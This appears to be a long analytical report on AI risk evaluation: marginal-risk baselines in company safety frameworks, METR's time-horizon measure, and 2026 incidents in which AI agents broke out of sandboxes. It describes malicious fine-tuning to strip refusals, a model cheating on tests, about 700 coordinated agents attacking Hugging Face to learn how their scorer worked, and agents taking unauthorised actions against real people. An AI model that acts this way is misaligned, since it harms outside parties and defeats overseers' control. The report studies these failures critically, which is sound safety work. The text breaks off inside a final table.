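| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | The level of security, if publicly available models with similar abilities have weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | The threshold, which a model meets only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
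| Microsoft | February 2025 | The model's risk rating, which takes account of its uplift over available tools, including open models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | The threshold, if "existing tools" include other companies' models |

A company that compares its model with competitors' models only to choose safeguards still has to acknowledge that its model is dangerous. If the comparison is part of the danger threshold, the model may never cross that threshold, and the company then doesn't have to justify weaker safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Microsoft for making its risk rating depend partly on how much risk other companies are willing to take.

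Meta's critical threshold applies only if the catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, and either would be enough for an attack, neither model meets the threshold because the attack could happen without it. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law, in which a worker has been exposed to asbestos at five mines and exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the illness, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

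### OpenAI's open-weight release

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, which anyone can download, alter and run. A company cannot recall such a model, and users can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI tried to find out what the larger model could do if misused.

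They call their method malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model to comply with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then made it as capable as they could in biology, using specialist data and web browsing, and separately in hacking, using security puzzles. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

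OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) asks whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons or for hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The biological threshold is defined against the tools of 2021, so OpenAI used a fixed baseline for that part of the decision and a rolling one for the comparison with open models.

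Wallace and colleagues judged whether the model reached High by comparing it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below that threshold. On OpenAI's own biology tests, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two were about equal on average. In hacking, gpt-oss scored below o3, and neither could complete any simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area.

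The open models in the comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before its malicious fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version was generally the strongest, and it beat DeepSeek's model with browsing by about 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

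"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models, and it didn't give them all the same tools, so the real gap between gpt-oss and its rivals may be smaller than the measured one. But the paper used limited training data and fairly simple software, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than the paper did.

### What a pre-AI baseline would have shown

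Wallace and colleagues did not test novices who had only older tools, so nobody knows exactly how gpt-oss would have compared with a pre-AI baseline. On written tasks, the rise over that baseline would almost certainly have been much larger than the rise over existing open models. To use invented scores, if novices with the tools of 2021 got 15 on a biology test, the best existing open model got 50 and fine-tuned gpt-oss got 54, the rise would be 4 points over the open model and 39 over the novices.

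The comparisons with human experts provide some evidence. After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss beat the experts' score of roughly 20% on long written questions about creating biological threats, but it did worse than strong experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Trials of novices using models from the same period had similarly mixed results.

A pre-AI baseline might therefore not have changed OpenAI's decision, since a large rise in written test scores doesn't necessarily mean a model can meaningfully help someone make a weapon. But it would have shown the public how much open models had already improved. "Slightly better than DeepSeek" is reassuring only if DeepSeek's model was acceptably safe, which the comparison can't establish.

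The comparison with o3 better supports the release because it relates gpt-oss to the High threshold, which doesn't move when other companies release models. OpenAI could have chosen ChatGPT Agent, a newer and more capable system that it was already treating as High in biology. Scoring below ChatGPT Agent would have made gpt-oss look safer without showing that it was below the threshold.

Wallace and colleagues warn that measuring marginal risk isn't enough, because a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or Critical levels without any clear jump. Nobody can withdraw an open model, so gpt-oss became a permanent part of the baseline for later releases.

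### Small steps and a rising total

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Jide Alaga and Michael Chen make the general argument that if developers compare each model with the riskiest models already available, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable, as in the earlier example of five models. Alaga and Chen would let developers keep making such comparisons, but want them to state which baseline they use, be more open about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes too high.

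Adding up the steps is harder when several companies are involved, because no company has comparable results for the others' models. Each company can reasonably judge its own contribution to be small, and no one is responsible for tracking the total.

Standards can also fall suddenly. If one company drops its safeguards, others may follow to stay competitive, so the least careful developer sets the standard for all. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that this could start even earlier if companies take account of the risks they expect from competitors' future models, because each may behave recklessly in the expectation that the others will.

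OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival prevents part of this. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 50%. The promise alone would keep OpenAI from going below 50% but would let it drop to 51%, allowing 49% of dangerous requests through instead of 1%. Most of the protection against such a drop therefore has to come from OpenAI's other condition, that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase.

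### What a company would have to verify

Williams and colleagues explain why that condition is hard to check. A company first has to establish that the rival's model has crossed the capability threshold, and Anthropic could not determine this even for its own Claude Opus 4 before releasing it. Outsiders have less evidence, because rivals may test differently or exaggerate their models' performance.

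The company must then show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Rivals keep some safeguards secret and apply others before release, so nobody can observe them by using the finished product. A company that overlooks these safeguards will lower its own protections for no good reason.

Finally, the company has to show that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. If it had an independent 80% chance of being right at each of these three stages, it would be right at all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). Commercial pressure makes mistakes that favor lowering safeguards more likely.

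Even a company that knew everything about its rival could increase the total harm, because many harms grow with the number of users. Suppose a chatbot without a certain safeguard seriously harms one user in 100,000. A rival that offers such a chatbot to 10 million users harms 100 people. If a company with 40 million other users removes the same safeguard, it harms another 400, although its model is no worse than the rival's.

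Deliberate misuse is different, since one attacker may need only one model. But attackers might not know that the rival's model can help them, or might find it hard to switch, particularly from a hosted chatbot to a model they must run themselves. They can also combine models. Suppose an attack has two stages, and one model succeeds at the first 90% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, while another does the reverse. Either model alone completes the attack 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), but an attacker who uses each for its stronger stage succeeds 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). A company that compared the two overall would find them equally capable and conclude that its own model added nothing.

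### The case for considering competitors

The best defence of this approach is that one developer's restraint may not make the world safer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's early policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, it called this a collective action problem. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

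That is a serious argument against an unconditional promise to pause, but a less convincing reason to weaken the safeguards on a product already on sale. A company can keep a filter that blocks weapons questions and still compete, unless the filter is very expensive or drives customers away.

The size of one developer's contribution also matters. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* compares AI developers to a virus laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. Equally careless laboratories elsewhere wouldn't make that risk acceptable. Biosecurity researchers sometimes reason that one more laboratory adds little risk if many already work with a virus, but Williams and colleagues note that they do so under strict regulation.

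The discussion of *Marginal risk is BS* includes an estimate that, with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. One participant objects with an example of three developers, each with a probability of 80%. If these are independent chances of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%. If each developer had a 1% chance instead, removing one would cut the total by about a third, from 2.97% to 1.99%.

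The developer in the 80% case adds 3.2 percentage points to the risk, more than three times what the developer in the 1% case adds. Its share looks small only because the total is so large, so the marginal argument sounds most persuasive when everyone else is already extremely dangerous.

Another participant says that developers aren't really relying on marginal risk, because they believe their involvement improves the odds of a good outcome. That may be true of some companies, but that belief is about benefits, and comparing models' dangerous capabilities can't test it.

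### Anthropic's duty to report absolute risk

Anthropic has tried to report absolute risk while still considering competitors' models. Its Risk Reports must assess, for each threat, the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. The company must also acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the existing risk.

If Anthropic finds the industry's risk high and relies partly on competitors' models to justify proceeding, it must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs. It must also discuss the benefits of proceeding and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

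This addresses the problem Alaga and Chen describe, because a company can no longer report a small increase in risk and leave out the total. But Anthropic estimates the absolute risk itself and faces all the difficulties that made marginal risk attractive, and the policy sets no figure at which the company must stop. Reporting a risk is also a weaker obligation than keeping it at an acceptable level, which Anthropic still promised to do in May 2025.

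The current policy also uses competitors to raise standards. If every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay its own models until it can. If Anthropic clearly leads, it promises to delay as needed to contain the risk, while it believes its lead is significant. Both commitments apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had not reached that threshold. They also require strong evidence about rivals, which Anthropic admits it often won't have.

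### What happens when one company releases something new

A rolling baseline can catch a new capability regime when the first developer enters it, if somebody tests for it, but can miss the same capability in the next developer's model. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance of success with the best tools available, the same as in 2023. Developer A releases a model that raises the chance to 40%, and Developer B then releases one that raises it to 42%. Against a 2023 baseline, the rises are 38 and 40 percentage points. Against the best tools available just before each release, they are 38 and 2, so B's model looks almost harmless even though it can do nearly everything that made A's alarming.

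The frozen baseline has a different flaw. It greatly overstates B's contribution if A's model is freely available and can't be withdrawn, because B then adds only 2 points to the world's risk, not 40. This could lead to costly safeguards on B for little benefit. But readers can correct the error by subtracting A's 38 from B's 40, whereas they can't recover the total from B's figure of 2 unless they also know A's result and the original baseline.

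The rolling figure can also badly understate marginal risk, because it may ignore A's safeguards. If those safeguards keep attackers' success down to 5%, an unprotected release by B adds 37 points rather than 2. A sound rolling baseline would include only what attackers can get from existing models. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers, so a rival could not reasonably treat its full abilities as already available to criminals.

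New regimes can also reduce scrutiny of weaker models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation, for open models well below the closed-source frontier. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Cyber as High before it rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. An open model with abilities similar to GPT-5.6 Cyber's would have been close to the frontier before GPT-6 Cyber's release and further below it afterwards, though just as dangerous. The framework's fixed "red lines" should limit this problem, and it also recommends that developers review whether cumulative trends warrant different thresholds.

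Comparing models with competitors' can help find new abilities, because an evaluator who studies a rival's release may discover something that nobody had thought to test. But the evaluator then needs an older baseline to see how much has changed. In the earlier table of capabilities, the new model's ability to coordinate copies of itself was 60, but no test covered it. If its developer releases the model and a competitor adds the test a year later, the competitor's own model might score 62, a rise of 2 over the best available model. The jump from 0 to 60 would never appear in either company's results, because it became part of the baseline before anyone measured it.

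## METR's fixed set of tasks and its upper limit

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It gives every model the same tasks and reports a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. This indicates how hard a task a model can do, while a comparison between two companies' models can show only which is stronger. Both the tasks and the human baseline times stay fixed as models improve.

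### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. The tasks all involved software engineering or research and ranged from 1 second to 16 hours of human work, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers check for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve relating the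 agent's chance of success to the length of the task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve uses the logarithm of length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same increase as going from four to eight.

Suppose a model attempts six tasks ten times each, with these invented results:

| Human time | Successes in 10 attempts | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 | 80% |
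| 30 minutes | 7 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 3 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 11% |

The last column comes from a logistic curve that fits the results closely:

chance of success = 60 ÷ (60 + task length in minutes)

The curve reaches 50% at 60 minutes and 80% at 15 minutes, so these are the model's 50% and 80% horizons. Real models show a similar gap. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

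A 2-hour horizon measures task difficulty by how long the work takes people. In a January note, METR (2026) corrected the misreading that it means a model can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. A model with a 2-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every 2-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

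### Too few long tasks

METR can place the curve accurately only if a model fails a fair number of tasks. In the invented example, suppose a better model fails only one attempt, at the 8-hour task. Its curve must cross 50% beyond 8 hours, where there are no results. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, as they did for the first model, then 90% success at 8 hours implies a horizon of 72 hours. If the odds fall to a quarter with each doubling, the horizon is 24 hours. Both curves fit the results well, so the estimated horizon depends mostly on an assumption about the slope.

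METR had few long tasks from the start. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the researchers behind the measure said the team had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 one- to four-hour tasks in the first suite. With so few, a developer might noticeably raise its model's result by training it on similar problems.

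METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 with version 1.1. The number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. In another project, METR assumed that skilled programmers cost $150 an hour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, having three people attempt one 40-hour task would cost $18,000, and some might fail.

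In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called the larger suite "nearly saturated". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that this was twice the estimate for the previous leader, released only two months earlier, but that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up. In May METR reported Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That was an honest way to report the result, but it doesn't distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 200-hour one.

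In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that Mythos exhausted the suite only at 50% success, and that METR would have plenty of room left if it required 80%. He is right, but the extra room is limited. If 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, the higher threshold adds a little over two doublings. At one doubling every four months, a common estimate of the recent pace, the suite would last about nine months longer.

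Estimates were also imprecise for models below the ceiling. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable. METR's chart shows change over several years well, but a safety framework requires judgments about individual models, which need more precise estimates.

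METR published newer results on 20 November 2026. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks far longer than those in the old suite and shows that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

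### How to score a model that cheats

Longer tasks would not have solved the problem that METR met in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. Cheating means breaking the rules of a task or exploiting a loophole, and METR normally counts it as failure, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains. R&D World gives the results under three scoring rules:

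| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours |

An invented example shows why the rule for counting cheating can matter so much. Suppose a model attempts an 8-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly twice and cheats five times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% (3 out of 5) if METR excludes those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. On a curve with the same slope as in the first example, the horizons would be about 3.4, 12 and 32 hours, respectively.

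METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure probably underestimates Sol, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to finish the task properly. Counting cheating as success assumes that real work offers the same shortcuts. Excluding the cheating attempts may overestimate Sol, because models may cheat most on tasks they can't otherwise do. Excluding them also removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement.

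If a company required stronger safeguards at a horizon of 24 hours, Sol would fall below the limit under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. Skill at finding loopholes also matters for risk because it could help a model get around security controls. A score that records only success or failure doesn't measure this skill. METR should report each model's cheating rate alongside its horizon, then close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks.

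METR's account of the test was not fully independent. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post because METR had received sensitive information.

### Revised scores and older models

METR's scale has also changed. For version 1.1, METR re-estimated results for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some had been far behind the best models of their time, and some, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The early part of METR's trend therefore still depends on the first suite.

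Most of the new estimates were within the confidence intervals of the old ones, but those intervals were wide. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose 56%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, though the model had not changed.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less, so it made progress look slower (METR, 2026). For example, if an old model stays at 1 hour and a new one falls from 10 hours to 8, the apparent gain falls from tenfold to eightfold.

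Readers can easily mix up the versions. Lee's article, published after the correction, gives GPT-5 a horizon of 3 hours, but METR's FAQ still used 2 hours 17 minutes in May. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is about 5.3 times the older figure and 4 times the newer one.

### The people who set the scale

METR times people who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. But they start with little background knowledge of the task, as a new employee or freelancer would. An expert who already knew the project would usually be faster, so METR thinks its times are probably too long.

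On the other hand, METR's averages leave out failed attempts, which makes some times too short. If two people finish a task in four hours and a third gives up after ten, the task counts as four hours long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failures would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's scale is therefore much better for measuring growth than for establishing what a particular model can do.

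The growth rate could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would then seem shorter than they should, and recent progress would look too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the necessary data.

METR partly meets Wei and colleagues' call for rigorous and transparent human baselines. It gives people and agents similar instructions and publishes its analysis code and raw data. Its recruitment is weaker, and Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the sample is exceedingly small and biased towards METR's peers. The human baseline now matters most for the longest tasks, but METR had no measured human times for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1.

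Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In Lee's figures, the best horizons rose from 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, almost entirely within the 2-to-30-minute range. Comparing the multiples understates how much harder the later rise to 12 hours was.

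Programmers now commonly work with AI, and many would probably finish these tasks faster than the people METR timed. Suppose a task that once took 8 hours now takes 2 with an assistant. If METR updated the human times, a model's time horizon might drop from 8 hours to 2 even though the model was no worse. Keeping the old times avoids this and gives METR something close to a pre-AI baseline, provided the people it timed didn't rely on AI. However, a task labeled as 8 hours may no longer take anyone that long.

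New tasks make this harder, because METR has to time them with people who are already used to AI, like the volunteers in the biology trials, and then plot those times on the same axis as the older ones. METR should at least publish which AI tools people could use for each task.

### Work that does not fit the scale

A computer had to be able to score all of METR's original tasks. Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways this requirement and other choices made the tasks unlike real work. No task involved cooperating or competing with other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized mistakes. Lee notes that in real work, goals can change during a project and people may disagree about whether the result is any good.

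These differences affect scores. In its first study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and Witkin points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. That figure is out of date because the models were from early 2025. In later work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

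Companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Treated as points on a curve like METR's, these figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, far below the 16 hours or more that Mythos had already reached on METR's tasks.

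*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds that estimates based on METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. But Naam inferred those estimates from models' scores on a different index, and some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but METR's horizons probably overstate what agents can do in ordinary research.

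METR tried to cover some of this missing work in its November update. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR chose such tasks for their relevance to automating AI research. That question had become more pressing earlier that month, when METR claimed in a heavily redacted study that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

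METR has also tried a measure that doesn't depend on passing or failing, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The test has no fixed top score because an agent can always try to make training a little faster. The agents started from a record set in March 2026, after people had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. If METR started from the latest record each time, it would have a rolling baseline and a harder test for each new model.

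Even a much longer suite would give little credit for the ability to do many separate tasks at once. METR defines a task as a coherent piece of work that can't easily be split into independent parts, so solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times. This is a sensible way to measure difficulty, but if 1,000 copies of a model each searched a different program for security flaws, they could do a great deal of damage in an hour, and the model's time horizon would still be one hour.

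## Agents acting outside their tests: the incidents of 2026

A time horizon is weak evidence of what many copies of a model can do together. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together without permission and broke into Hugging Face. One way to check the earlier evaluations is to compare what evaluators tested with what the agents did.

### What happened in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have kept it away from the internet and other agents.

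About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate anyway, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) confirms that agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied private data.

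Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in a summary with the same title as METR's report that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that they had worked out how to generate the answers within hours, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could make their cheating look legitimate. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack. METR based its account on about 1,300 transcripts and the messages, but it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents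 that it says are often unreliable.

Two other cases came to light around the same time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused internal use of a model built for long-running tasks after the model worked around its restrictions, once by breaking out of its sandbox to post results on a public website. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* states that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test at the institute. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and Sol took 2.

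### What evaluators had measured beforehand

A test of ability measures what a model can do when asked, while a test of inclination measures what it does without being asked or after being told not to.

OpenAI's framework was mostly about ability. The April 2025 version listed long-range autonomy only as a research category, with no threshold. That had probably not changed by July 2026, because OpenAI seems to have published no newer version.

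Evaluators had done some work on what models are inclined to do. METR had already found in June that Sol cheated unusually often on its tasks. About a week after the attack, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating in hacking evaluations had tried to cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports rates of 12.6% of runs for Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. But these per-run rates give little idea of what a thousand agents will do once they can exchange messages.

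| | Mostly tested before July | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | One at a time | About 700 together |
| Length | Single runs, often short | Joint projects that outlasted single runs |
| Ability or inclination | Ability, plus cheating within a run | An unrequested attack on another company |

Real cases had also given little warning of the scale. Ajeya Cotra, another investigator, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that six months earlier the typical public example was a single agent editing its test cases or opening an answer file. Even after OpenAI's first announcement, she expected to find only a few agents that had broken out separately.

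OpenAI found that its long-horizon model failed in ways "not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations", and wrote new evaluations based on those failures. It had probably discovered this gap before the attack, because it had restored access to the model several weeks before 20 July.

### An outdated comparator

AISI provides the best evidence that old assumptions played a part. It had given its agents open internet access because it considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before. OpenAI similarly says it designed its network controls around its understanding of the threat at the time.

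These assumptions had become outdated, but they were not reference baselines. AISI used its assumption to decide how tightly to confine agents, and never subtracted an old model's score from a new one's. If anything, a comparison with older models would have made the problem more obvious. OpenAI says its previous models stopped when they met a sandbox restriction, while its long-horizon model spent an hour looking for a way around one. A comparison with either a 2023 model or the previous release would show that difference, but only if somebody ran a test that could reveal it.

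A size-based comparator that required new tests only after a large rise in training compute would probably not have triggered them for the research model, which was comparable in scale to Sol. Such a rule might also have missed OpenAI's first reasoning model. But there is no sign that OpenAI relied on one in this case, and it was already testing the research model when the attack happened. An outdated comparator is therefore the least convincing of the three explanations.

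### Missing tests

The evidence that evaluators lacked the right tests is much better. OpenAI did not build an evaluation of how readily models attack systems outside their task until after the incident. It also plans to expand its tests of how agents interact, and to run its behavioural evaluations on models it uses only internally. These plans correspond closely to what went wrong, although a company can add a test for appearances' sake.

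Testing agents one at a time can badly understate what a group can do. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a useful exposed password, an evaluator who tests ten isolated agents has a 99% chance of seeing no successes. Among 700 agents, there is about a 50% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰), and if that agent shares the password, all 700 have it. In a similar case in July, one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others.

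METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some experiments required an agent to ruin its own chance of passing to get information for the others, which would make no sense for an agent working by itself. But METR also reports that the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period it studied, and that it could not tell how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

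The agents mostly discussed with each other tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. There were 198 of these among the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some were probably impossible. They made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join these discussions when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

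AISI now plans extra checks that its tasks can be solved in the intended way. This is sensible for measuring ability, since an impossible task reveals nothing about it, and evaluators normally regard such tasks as mistakes. But AISI should also keep some impossible tasks, in a simulation with no route to the outside world, because they can reveal a great deal about what models are inclined to do when honest work can't succeed.

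### A failure of containment and behaviour

OpenAI had already seen its agents communicating and breaking out, so it didn't need a new test to discover either behavior. Agents began leaving each other messages during training in May, and by 26 May an internal team had noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that an internal software service had been taken over with administrator-level control, and OpenAI later traced the takeover to its agents. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

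Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings. OpenAI partly agrees, saying that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how significant the messages were, and that some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response. It also estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate was made with hindsight, but the original response was certainly slow. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

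Training had made the behaviour worse. OpenAI found that some agents earned rewards for copying hidden answers or exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings, and that both became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. A test of hacking ability detects this poorly because an agent that finds an unexpected way in may look more skilled.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the same model's tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and agent software from OpenAI's commercial products. This setup is unlikely to make the model a hundred times worse at hacking, so a capability score would be a poor guide to which setup is safer.

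Almost all the evidence on containment comes from OpenAI. METR's agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", and it has an obvious interest in describing it that way. Its list of missed warnings is more believable because it embarrasses the company.

Poor containment and badly trained behaviour are the best explanations for the attack. Its scale came as such a surprise because tests were missing, and the lack of tests may also have contributed to the poor containment. If OpenAI had seen in a simulation what hundreds of cooperating agents could do, it might not have restarted the evaluations two days after finding a serious break-in.

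### GPT-6 Astra and the older models

AISI later built a test from what it had learned. It put models in a full simulation, with no live systems, and recorded whether they attacked software outside the scope of their task. The attacks it looked for resembled the worst case in its own incident, in which an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. AISI ran GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the hacking filters off, alongside two older models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each completed such an attack:

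| Model | Completed an unrequested attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
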